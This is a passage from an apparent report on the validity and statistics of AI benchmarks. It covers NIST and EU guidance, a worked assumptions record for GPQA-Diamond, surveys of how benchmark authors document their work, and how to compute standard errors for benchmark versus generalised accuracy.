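Each of those relationships calls for different evidence. Suppose a firm wants a system to fix bugs in its payroll software. A test made of bugs from that software measures the ability directly, so the firm mainly needs to show that the sample covers the usual kinds of bug. A quiz on programming concepts is only related to the ability, so the firm needs an argument, preferably from experienced programmers, that people or systems that know the concepts can also fix the bugs. If the firm uses the quiz to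 predict how many bugs a system will fix, it needs records of systems that have both taken the quiz and tried to fix such bugs.

The Network also warns that automation can distort the choice of concept, since evaluators tend to choose whatever a machine can score. But its document does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it still have to work out what the final score means.

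In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, which covers all kinds of AI systems. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, as the draft is titled, sets out a method for building a custom assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation starts from its own objectives, then assembles a series of "events" that produce data on the concepts it cares about. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, lists the four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

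NIST has continued to publish documents on related subjects. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of benchmark scores. In November, NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

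The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to law. According to the Network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result does not come from some other factor, such as a bug in the test, and external validity means it also holds in real-world conditions.

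Construct validity is not on that list. External validity overlaps with it somewhat, since a test of the wrong concept will often fail to predict what happens in other settings. But a company might show that a model's score on virology exam questions is repeatable, free of bugs and much the same under realistic prompts, without showing that the score is a good measure of the model's ability to help somebody grow a virus.

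The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show this some other way.

| Guidance | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? | Advice on linking score and concept |
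|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Playbook, Measure 2.5 | In use, with an update to follow the framework's revision | No | Document the assumptions in measurement models and test them statistically |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed in March | No | Choose benchmarks to fit the objective and qualify the claims |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, comments closed in October | No | Build the assessment from the organisation's own objectives |
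| Network best-practice document | Complete | No | Define the concept and record how the benchmark relates to it |
| EU Code of Practice | In use | Only as a commitment by signatories, but the AI Act's duty to evaluate is law | Demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

### A worked record for GPQA-Diamond

None of these documents contains a completed record for a well-known benchmark. The record below is an illustration with invented thresholds, and no evaluator has adopted it.

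GPQA-Diamond is a subset of 198 four-option questions from GPQA. It includes only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Developers often cite scores on it as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning.

A hypothetical university wants a system to check doctoral students' calculations, and plans to use GPQA-Diamond scores to choose one. It defines the concept as the ability to reach correct answers to unfamiliar graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology through several steps of inference. The definition leaves out designing experiments, choosing research questions and interpreting messy data. The proxy is the percentage of the 198 questions that a system gets right, with one attempt at each.

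The university also needs a measurement model. A simple one supposes that a system can get a question right by reasoning, by remembering the answer, or by guessing:

X = R + K + (1 − R − K)/4

R is the share of questions the system solves by reasoning. K is the share it cannot solve but whose answers it remembers. It guesses at the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right on each. Anyone who reads X as a measure of reasoning assumes that K is zero, or at least the same for every system. K adds to the systematic error in the earlier equation.

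The record then has one row for each of the seven types of assumption from the previous section.

| Claim | Reason for it | Evidence so far | Result that would refute it | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The university's scientists accept the definition | Graduate exams ask for much the same thing | None yet | Most of 20 scientists say it leaves out something essential | Quote the definition next to the score |
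| 2. The questions cover all three sciences | Specialists wrote them | Mixed: 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics, 19 in biology | More than a fifth of the main syllabus topics are missing | Make no separate claim about biology |
| 3. Systems reason their way to the answers instead of remembering them | Non-experts did badly even with web access, so the answers are hard to look up | Weak: the questions have been available since 2023 | The score falls by more than 10 points on rewritten questions | Until somebody runs this test, write "answers questions", not "reasons" |
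| 4. A single average can represent three sciences | Many of the same skills, such as algebra, help in all three | None yet | The ranking of systems changes when each science counts equally | Report three scores as well as the average |
| 5. The answer key and the marking program are right | Experts checked the questions | Fairly good, though checkers can share a mistake | Specialists find errors in more than 4 questions | Ignore gaps of a point or two near the top |
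| 6. The test works equally well for every system | All systems get the same prompt and settings | None yet | The ranking changes under another reasonable prompt | Compare only scores from the same settings |
| 7. Systems with higher scores are better at checking students' work | Both jobs need subject knowledge and several steps of inference | None yet | Higher-scoring systems find no more of the known errors in 100 pieces of student work | Use the score to draw up a shortlist, not to make the final choice |

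Some of the rows matter more than they appear to. Because there are only 19 biology questions, a system could get all of them wrong and everything else right, and still score 90%. If each science counted equally, the same system would score 67%. A university with a large biology department would want to know this before buying the system.

The third row is the one that separates reasoning from memory. Take two systems that both score 85%. System C solves 70% of the questions by reasoning and remembers another 10%. System D solves 40% and remembers another 40%. Now specialists rewrite the questions so that the old answers no longer apply, but the reasoning is equally hard. K drops to zero for both systems, and they have to guess at whatever they cannot solve:

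System C: 0.70 + 0.30/4 = 77.5%

System D: 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 55%

C's score falls by 7.5 points and D's by 30, so with a threshold of 10 points, the claim holds for C but not for D.

The rewritten questions might be harder than the originals, in which case even a system that remembered nothing would lose points. One precaution is to include a system whose training ended before GPQA came out. If its score falls too, the new questions are probably harder. The test also doesn't separate reasoning from textbook knowledge, because a system that remembers a method can apply it to new numbers. The university could check for this by giving every system the facts each question requires and seeing whether the ranking changes.

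The fifth row has become more important as scores have risen. The leading systems passed 90% in late 2025, so they now miss fewer than 20 questions, and half a dozen errors in the answer key could explain much of the remaining differences. Wrong keys can distort other measurements too. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the Princeton researchers found that grading errors made agents look overconfident, because agents that were sure of correct answers were marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's estimates of its own success looked better.

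For this university, the seventh row is the weakest. Salaudeen and colleagues noted that the paper that introduced GPQA did not test whether scores predict success on other scientific questions, and checking a student's work differs from the benchmark more than answering those questions does. For now, the university could fairly report that a system answered 85% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly under stated settings, and that nobody has yet tested whether it had memorized the answers or whether it can check students' calculations.

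### Where to keep the record

In the Playbook, NIST recommends two existing formats, the model card and the datasheet. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, and a datasheet describes a dataset's collection process and suitable uses. In 2024 Anna Sokol and colleagues proposed BenchmarkCards, a similar standard format for describing a benchmark's purpose, method, data sources and limitations.

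A benchmark card is a good place for the parts of a record that are the same for every evaluator. The coverage of GPQA-Diamond and the accuracy of its answer key do not depend on who runs it, so the second and fifth rows could go on a shared card. The prompts, settings and intended use belong in each evaluator's own report.

Templates for such reports also exist. STREAM, published in 2025, lists what developers should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an example of a finished report. The last six of its 21 pages are appendices on the benchmarks, the evaluation setup and the statistical model. Its introduction distinguishes CAISI's own tests from the developer's reported results.

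Both kinds of document should carry a review date. By 2023, the toxicity benchmark RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, yet researchers were still using it after 2024, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The paper argues that evaluators should release the results for every item, not just summaries, whenever law and ethics allow. Each release would include the question, the test conditions, the system's response and the score.

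Item-level results let outsiders look for faulty questions, which an average score doesn't reveal. Suppose ten systems take a test, and we compare the five with the highest totals to the five with the lowest. On a typical question, all five strong systems and two of the weak ones answer correctly, a difference of 100% minus 40%, or 60 points. On another question, one strong system and four weak ones are marked correct, so the difference is −60 points. That question is more likely to have a wrong answer key than to mislead capable systems, and a specialist can settle which by reading it.

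To show that large releases are possible, the researchers built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage ranges from 11 to 252 models per dataset. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the version each model received, so a reader can check whether two models were given the same prompt. Similar data for GPQA-Diamond would let a reader calculate separate scores for the three sciences and see which questions every leading model misses.

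The researchers also compare the average scores of 66 older models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with those of 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The newer models score higher despite the harder test. The researchers point out that nobody can tell from averages alone whether the models are more capable or have seen the questions. Item-level results can help with that, but they provide no evidence on the seventh row of the record. The university will have to try the systems on students' work, however closely it studies the 198 questions.

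### Cost, leaks and box-ticking

Recording assumptions costs little compared with testing them. If a specialist needs two hours to rewrite each GPQA-Diamond question and charges $100 an hour, rewriting all 198 would cost about $40,000. Rewriting a random sample of 60 would cost $12,000 and would still reveal a fall as large as System D's. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have small budgets, but does not say which of its practices they should prioritize.

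Evaluators can save work by claiming less. A university that wanted to know only how well systems answer multiple-choice science questions could leave out the seventh row and most of the third. Sharing also helps, because once somebody has checked the answer key, nobody else needs to. OpenEval notes that every benchmark run already produces item-level data, which evaluators usually discard after calculating the averages. The OpenEval team considers converting all of this data to one format too much work for any single research group, so it has been building an AI-assisted converter and hopes that others will contribute.

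A more awkward objection is that good documentation can damage the test it describes. If evaluators publish questions and answers, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises K. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that handle both images and text.

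If an evaluator keeps its questions secret, outsiders cannot check them for ambiguity. As a compromise, the evaluator can publish the score for each question under a code number, with its subject but not its text. This is enough for the comparison of strong and weak systems described above and for separate subject scores. The evaluator can also let independent specialists read the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish them in full once the test is no longer in use. Withholding item-level results for GPQA-Diamond would now protect very little, because its questions have been in circulation for years. But the case for secrecy is strong for a new test of dangerous biological knowledge, even after the test has been retired.

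Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An organisation can fill in all seven rows with plausible sentences, run none of the tests, and produce a document that makes a weak score look well supported. Corporate Compliance Insights warns compliance staff not to treat "passed TEVV" as the goal, but to ask whether the evaluation was designed to provide the information they need. Because almost all the guidance is voluntary, often nobody outside the organisation will check.

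The column of refuting results offers some protection if the evaluator fills it in before seeing any scores. Researchers call this preregistration, and the Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations. If the university has published its 10-point threshold in advance, it cannot easily dismiss a 30-point fall as minor. It could still choose a threshold so generous that no system would fail, but readers could see the number and object to it. Recording missing evidence also helps readers. Four of the seven evidence entries in the GPQA-Diamond record read "none yet", so a buyer can see what to ask for before signing a contract.

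## How often do benchmark authors state and support their assumptions?

Most language-model benchmark authors say what they are trying to measure, but only about half offer any argument that they have measured it, and about one in six use statistics to compare systems. These figures come from Bean and colleagues' November 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, which is still the most detailed evidence on the question.

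### A count of 445 benchmarks

The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened the titles and abstracts and discarded papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. On a sample of 50 papers, it kept eight of the nine that a person judged relevant, plus two that the person did not. The team's 29 experts then divided the 522 papers by specialty and kept 445.

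A reviewer answered questions about each paper's phenomenon (the concept), task, metric (the scoring rule) and claims. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, so readers can see how much the answers depended on the reviewer.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The authors define the concept | 78.2% | 54% |
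| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 49% |
| The authors chose at least some items for convenience | 39.3% | 38% |
| They compare results with other benchmarks | 35.2% | 61% |
| They compare systems with people | 32.4% | 80% |
| They use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not given |
| They offer evidence of validity | 53.4% | 54% |

Choosing items for convenience means taking whatever data is easy to get. In 12.3% of benchmarks, the authors chose all their items this way, and in another 27.0% they combined it with other methods. (Reviewers could tick several sampling methods, so the 38% in that row is the average overlap between their answers.)

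A contested definition is not necessarily a fault. "Harmlessness" means different things to different people, and an author who picks one meaning and writes it down has done what Wallach and colleagues ask. The 22% of authors who give no definition leave readers guessing. Still, only about 41% of the benchmarks have a stated definition that most researchers would accept, so for most of them, two readers could interpret the same score as measuring different things.

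The figure for validity evidence is based on a loose standard. It includes authors who pointed out that their tasks came from real work or suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Those are reasons to expect a benchmark to be valid, but they don't test whether it is.

The low agreement between reviewers matters most for the first row. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66% of papers (0.78² + 0.22²), but the reviewers agreed on only 54%. They probably had different ideas of what counts as an explicit definition. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* criticizes benchmark documentation for leaving definitions implicit, and one reader may accept an implicit definition that another rejects. The first author later read through all the annotations, which may have removed some inconsistencies,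 but the 78% is best taken as a rough figure.

Reviewers agreed much more often, 93% of the time, on whether a paper's claims fitted the definition it used. They judged that the claims fitted in 435 papers and did not in 18. So if people read too much into benchmark scores, they may mostly do so after publication, or they may rely on definitions broad enough to allow almost any claim.

### Eight recommendations, tried on GSM8K

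Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from the review: define the concept, measure only that concept, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They don't expect every benchmark to follow all eight, but they ask authors to explain any they skip.

Convenience sampling can make a benchmark's scores misleading. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Suppose that a system gets 90% of such problems right, but only 60% when the numbers are large and awkward. It would score 90% on a benchmark made from AIME questions, but 75% in a job where half the problems have awkward numbers. An author who first listed the kinds of problem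 that the concept covers, and then drew items from each, would get an estimate close to 75%, even with a smaller test.

The team also applied the whole list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with mixed results. GSM8K's creators did well on sampling and statistics. They gave their question writers varied starting prompts, had people check the dataset, and reported standard deviations over several runs. They wrote the questions from scratch, so reused data was not a concern.

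They gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the benchmark, so other developers could test their systems without one. Bean and colleagues suggest letting systems answer with an arithmetic expression, such as 7 × 12 − 30, which the scoring program would calculate. That would remove most of the arithmetic from the test for every system.

Contamination was a more serious gap. Bean and colleagues would have kept some questions private and added a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. When other researchers later wrote new questions of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, which suggests that some systems had seen the originals. GSM8K's creators also did not analyse models' errors, though others later did and used the results to improve their models. The creators explained how their problems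 differed from earlier collections, but not how solving them relates to logical reasoning in general.

### Two earlier reviews

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, graded 24 widely used benchmarks against 46 criteria. They based the criteria on published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. At least two team members scored each benchmark and then agreed on a final score. Each criterion earned 15 points if fully met, 10 if partly met, 5 if only mentioned and 0 otherwise. They regarded an average of 10 as reasonably good.

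The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, which includes defining the concept and explaining how the task represents it, but only 6.2 for implementation. For 17 of the 24, the creators provided no easy way to rerun the published results, and for 14 they neither repeated their tests nor reported statistical uncertainty. MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both for their new models without mentioning the difference in quality.

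These grades measure a benchmark's workmanship. Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity because they thought judging it would take specialists in each field. They also weighted every criterion equally, so a benchmark's creators could offset points lost for a vague definition by commenting their code. GPQA illustrates the difference between workmanship and validity, since Salaudeen and colleagues found large gaps in the evidence that it measures general reasoning.

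*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed criticism of AI benchmarks. The preprint covered about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024, and the published version about 110. The team, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, started with Raji and colleagues' paper on the "everything" benchmark, checked its references and the later papers that cited it, and did the same for each relevant paper they found. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation and weak construct validity.

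Eriksson and colleagues cite a study which found that the documentation of benchmark datasets often has plenty of information on how to use the data but little on its shortcomings. Another study they cite looked at 30 models and found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. But Eriksson and colleagues set out to collect criticism, and by default they excluded papers that introduced new benchmarks. Their review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how common these problems are.

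All three teams found unclear concepts or weak support for what a score means, and little attention to statistical uncertainty. These findings are less independent than they seem, because Eriksson and colleagues cite BetterBench for some of their evidence, and all three teams base their definition of a benchmark on Raji and colleagues'. About 42% of the benchmarks in BetterBench came with repeated runs or a measure of uncertainty, while 16% of those in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The 16% is the better guide to an ordinary conference paper, because BetterBench covered well-known benchmarks, some of them not for language models, and gave credit for simply running a test more than once.

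### Has reporting improved?

The newest papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed are from 2024. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent review of 210 safety benchmarks. The benchmark's own blind spots, such as possible contamination, were explicitly documented for only 34% of them. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a system refused, typically without a confidence interval.

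Using a pass rate assumes that every failure matters equally, but authors seldom state this assumption. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and the authors gave a principled reason for the levels they chose, such as an industry standard, in only 14 cases.

Developers' own reports are also incomplete. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time. Of STREAM's 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what result would prove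 the developer's conclusion wrong. All three reports came out before STREAM did.

Reed and colleagues show why such details matter with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a version with one correct answer per question, which suggested no progress. When the test's creators later ran their harder version, in which a system has to pick out all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers had no way of knowing that the two models might score differently on another format.

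*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey from that year, combined public databases covering 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

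Missing settings make it hard to explain conflicting scores. The team could compare different organisations' scores for the same model on the same measure in 181 cases. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

The survey's most striking figure, that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation (about three of 28 fields), is also its weakest. Much of that information comes from summary cards that software generates from papers and websites, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. The typical benchmark is therefore probably one without a card, and its original paper might contain a good definition that the database lacks. *Evaluation Cards* treats the gaps as properties of the public record. That is fair for someone who relies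 on the databases, but a gap in a database doesn't show that the benchmark's authors wrote nothing down.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 using the same set of questions and counted how many each year discussed the validity of their benchmark. The later studies used different criteria, so comparing their figures with Bean and colleagues' cannot show whether reporting has improved since 2024. The questions and answers for the 445 papers are public, so another team could extend the count to papers from 2025 and 2026. That team would need clearer instructions on what counts as a definition, because disagreements among reviewers could otherwise hide a real change.

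### Missing evidence and well-documented mistakes

Branford and Kraft cite Bean and colleagues' figures and write that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. They show that many benchmark authors published no evidence of validity, but those authors may have had some, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has checked.

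Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and their accounts suggest that much of the work behind a benchmark can go unreported. One had built a mental-health benchmark. Even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, so the developer held training sessions and group discussions for the expert annotators and had them go through several rounds of labelling. Readers of the finished paper may see only an agreement score. The interviewees who worked in industry said that their companies based safety decisions on internal evaluations, using deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback, instead of published benchmarks. With only five interviewees, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, the study can't show how common this is. Buyers and regulators who have only the score also can't use unpublished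 evidence, however good it is.

A well-documented benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues describe a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs accurately in X-rays. It was detecting chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the training images of collapsed lungs. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. Such a test could have a precise definition of a collapsed lung, real hospital images and reported confidence intervals, and so satisfy much of Bean and colleagues' checklist. Discovering the problem would require checking which images the system got right and wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, accordingly treats a documented concept as a prerequisite for assessing validity, and uses the scores to assess it.

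## How far does a score generalise beyond the questions asked?

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. A university that chooses a system by its score wants to know how the system will do on other graduate-level science questions, including ones nobody has written yet. The score supports a conclusion about those only if the 198 behave like a random sample from a larger population. Miller (2024) makes this assumption explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asking readers to suppose that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population.

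In practice, that population is whatever questions the benchmark's creators would have produced if they had carried on in the same way, since nobody has a list of it. For GPQA-Diamond, "questions like these" means questions that would pass the same checks by experts and non-experts, in the same mix of subjects. Questions from an ordinary graduate exam would belong to a different population.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

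In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, which separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the benchmark's fixed set of items. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential items similar to them. The average score can estimate both, but the margins of error differ. The margin for benchmark accuracy reflects only any variation in the system's answers between runs, while the margin for generalised accuracy also reflects the chance involved in which questions ended up in the benchmark.

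NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, leaves evaluators to choose whether a score refers to the fixed set of questions or to a wider population of similar ones, and they should say which. Sometimes only the fixed set matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving theory test with published questions and of important open problems in mathematics. If a system proves a famous conjecture, the result matters without a larger sample of problems. But most benchmarks are supposed to measure an ability, so the error estimate has to include variation from the choice of questions. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's creators for publishing confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs, although the benchmark has fewer than 100 computer tasks for AI agents.

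### Deriving the two standard errors

Suppose that a system has a probability pᵢ of answering item i correctly, and that each answer scores 1 or 0. Two quantities describe how its scores vary:

B = the variance of pᵢ from one item to another

W = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance between runs on the same item

W is zero if a system always gets some items right and always gets the rest wrong, and B is zero if it is equally likely to get every item right. When answers are scored as right or wrong, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the system's overall accuracy.

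The evaluator gives the system n items, runs each one K times and averages all the answers. If the items are fixed, only the runs can vary. The average of K runs on item i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. To get the variance of the overall average, add these up for all n items and divide by n²:

squared error of benchmark accuracy = W/(nK)

If the evaluator could have drawn other items, each item's average varies for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, which contributes B, and the runs contribute W/K. Averaging over n independent items divides the sum by n:

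squared error of generalised accuracy = (B + W/K)/n

Here K divides only W, because asking the same question again does not reveal anything about other questions.

Now take n = 198, K = 4, B = 0.12 and W = 0.04. These values fit a system that scores 80%, since 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.8 × 0.2. The standard errors are the square roots:

benchmark accuracy: √(0.04/792) = 0.0071, or 0.7 percentage points

generalised accuracy: √(0.13/198) = 0.0256, or 2.6 percentage points

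A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. The evaluator could report 80% ± 1.4 points for the questions asked, but only 80% ± 5 points for similar questions. The larger margin is realistic, since the research group Epoch AI found standard errors of 2.6 or 2.7 points when it ran GPQA-Diamond on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large.

More runs reduce the two errors very unequally:

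| Runs per question | Error of benchmark accuracy (points) | Error of generalised accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The evaluator would need about four times as many questions to halve the error of generalised accuracy. Treating the 792 answers as if they came from 792 different questions would wrongly give an error of 1.4 points, which is twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and little more than half the correct figure for generalised accuracy.

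An evaluator who runs each question only once can still estimate the error of generalised accuracy, because that requires only the sum of B (differences between questions) and W (noise between runs). The error of benchmark accuracy requires W by itself, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that one run per question cannot separate W from B. Evaluators with several runs often calculate the spread of the total scores, but Wang shows that calculating the spread on each question and then averaging gives a much better estimate. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

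An interval of plus or minus two standard errors, calculated with these formulas, is most reliable when a test has many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when a system gets every question right or every question wrong. If it gets 20 out of 20, for example, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the estimated error. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 84% to 100%.

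### A real difference on these questions, perhaps not on others

Suppose system G scores 80% on the 198 questions and system H scores 77%, with the same B, W and K as before. G is almost certainly better on these questions, because the standard error of the gap is √2 × 0.7, or about 1 point, and the gap is about three times that.

For similar questions in general, the error of the gap is √2 × 2.6, or 3.6 points, so a 3-point lead could easily arise because the benchmark's creators happened to choose more questions that suit G. NIST notes that pairs of real models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

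The figure of 3.6 is too pessimistic, though, because both systems answered the same questions. If the sample contains unusually hard questions, both scores fall, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question. The squared error of the gap is then

(2B − 2C + 2W/K)/n

where C is the covariance between the two systems' success rates across questions, equal to their correlation times B.

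| What the 3-point gap refers to | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| These 198 questions | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Similar questions, ignoring the overlap | 3.6 | −4.1 to 10.1 |
| Similar questions, paired, correlation 0.5 | 2.7 | −2.2 to 8.2 |
| Similar questions, paired, correlation 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 5.9 |

Two systems are easier to compare when they tend to fail the same questions. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With a separate interval for each system, two systems scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing their answers to each question and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

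Differences between the top scores on GPQA-Diamond are now smaller than the possible error of generalised accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%, a gap of two questions, or one percentage point. For a score of 96.3%, the error could be as large as 1.3 points. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the benchmark as clearly saturated, meaning the leading systems have almost no room to improve.

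### Giving each question its own difficulty

Averages ignore which questions a system got right. Item response theory (IRT) uses that information by giving every question a difficulty. The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the system has a 50% chance. A system with θ = 1 has an 88% chance on a question with b = −1, a 50% chance when b = 1, and a 12% chance when b = 3. If its ability rises to 2, the chances become 95%, 73% and 27%. The same improvement in ability adds 23 points on the middle question but only 7 on the easy one, which is the flattening near the top that a straight-line model cannot express.

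Questions therefore differ in how informative they are. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another chapter of its textbook, measures the information in an answer as P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the system answers correctly. This is 0.25 for a question the system gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time, so about 25 of the easy questions provide as much information as one well-matched question.

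Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to a more general statistical method:

log[P/(1 − P)] = θ − b

This is a regression with one term for the system and one for the question. In a *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM), the analyst can give each system its own fixed value and treat the question difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. The model is "mixed" because it has both fixed and random terms. It can also include terms for factors such as the question's subject or language.

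The bell curve expresses the assumption about a wider population of questions. The analyst estimates benchmark accuracy by averaging P over the estimated difficulties of the benchmark's questions, and generalised accuracy by averaging P over the whole curve. If difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a system with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but its generalised accuracy is about 81%, because hard questions lower its chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

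This extra detail requires more assumptions. Using the one-parameter model means assuming that only one ability matters (other versions allow several) and that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one question does not help predict success on another. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists similar assumptions behind several common statistics for finding faulty questions. Wang is sceptical of IRT for language models, citing earlier research in which it did not work well, and argues that noisy answers make it hard to learn much from a few questions.

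### What NIST found with 22 models

NIST tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. NIST adds that this advantage depends on the mixed model being well specified, and that the method provides some ways to check this.

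GPQA's question writers labelled each question by level, and NIST compared the labels "undergrad – hard", "grad – hard" and "expert" with its estimates of how hard the questions were for the models. Surprisingly, the relationship was weak, and all three groups had about the same median difficulty. Perhaps people and language models find different questions hard, or perhaps the labels were inaccurate even for people. In either case, an evaluator who builds a shorter test with equal numbers of questions from each level can't assume that it will be as hard for a model as the original.

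Subject mattered more, and chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. A benchmark with less chemistry would probably have produced higher scores. An interval for generalised accuracy does not cover such a change, because it applies to questions with the same mix of subjects.

The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. Models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the penguin questions than on the fallacy questions, but the penguin questions varied more in difficulty, with some much harder than others.

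This affects whether an evaluator should use a budget for more runs or for new questions. For a score of 83%, B + W is about 0.14. Suppose that B is 0.11 for the penguins and 0.06 for the fallacies (NIST's summary does not give the values). Going from one run to ten would then cut the squared error of generalised accuracy by about half on the fallacies but by only a fifth on the penguins, so new questions would be a better use of the budget for the penguins.

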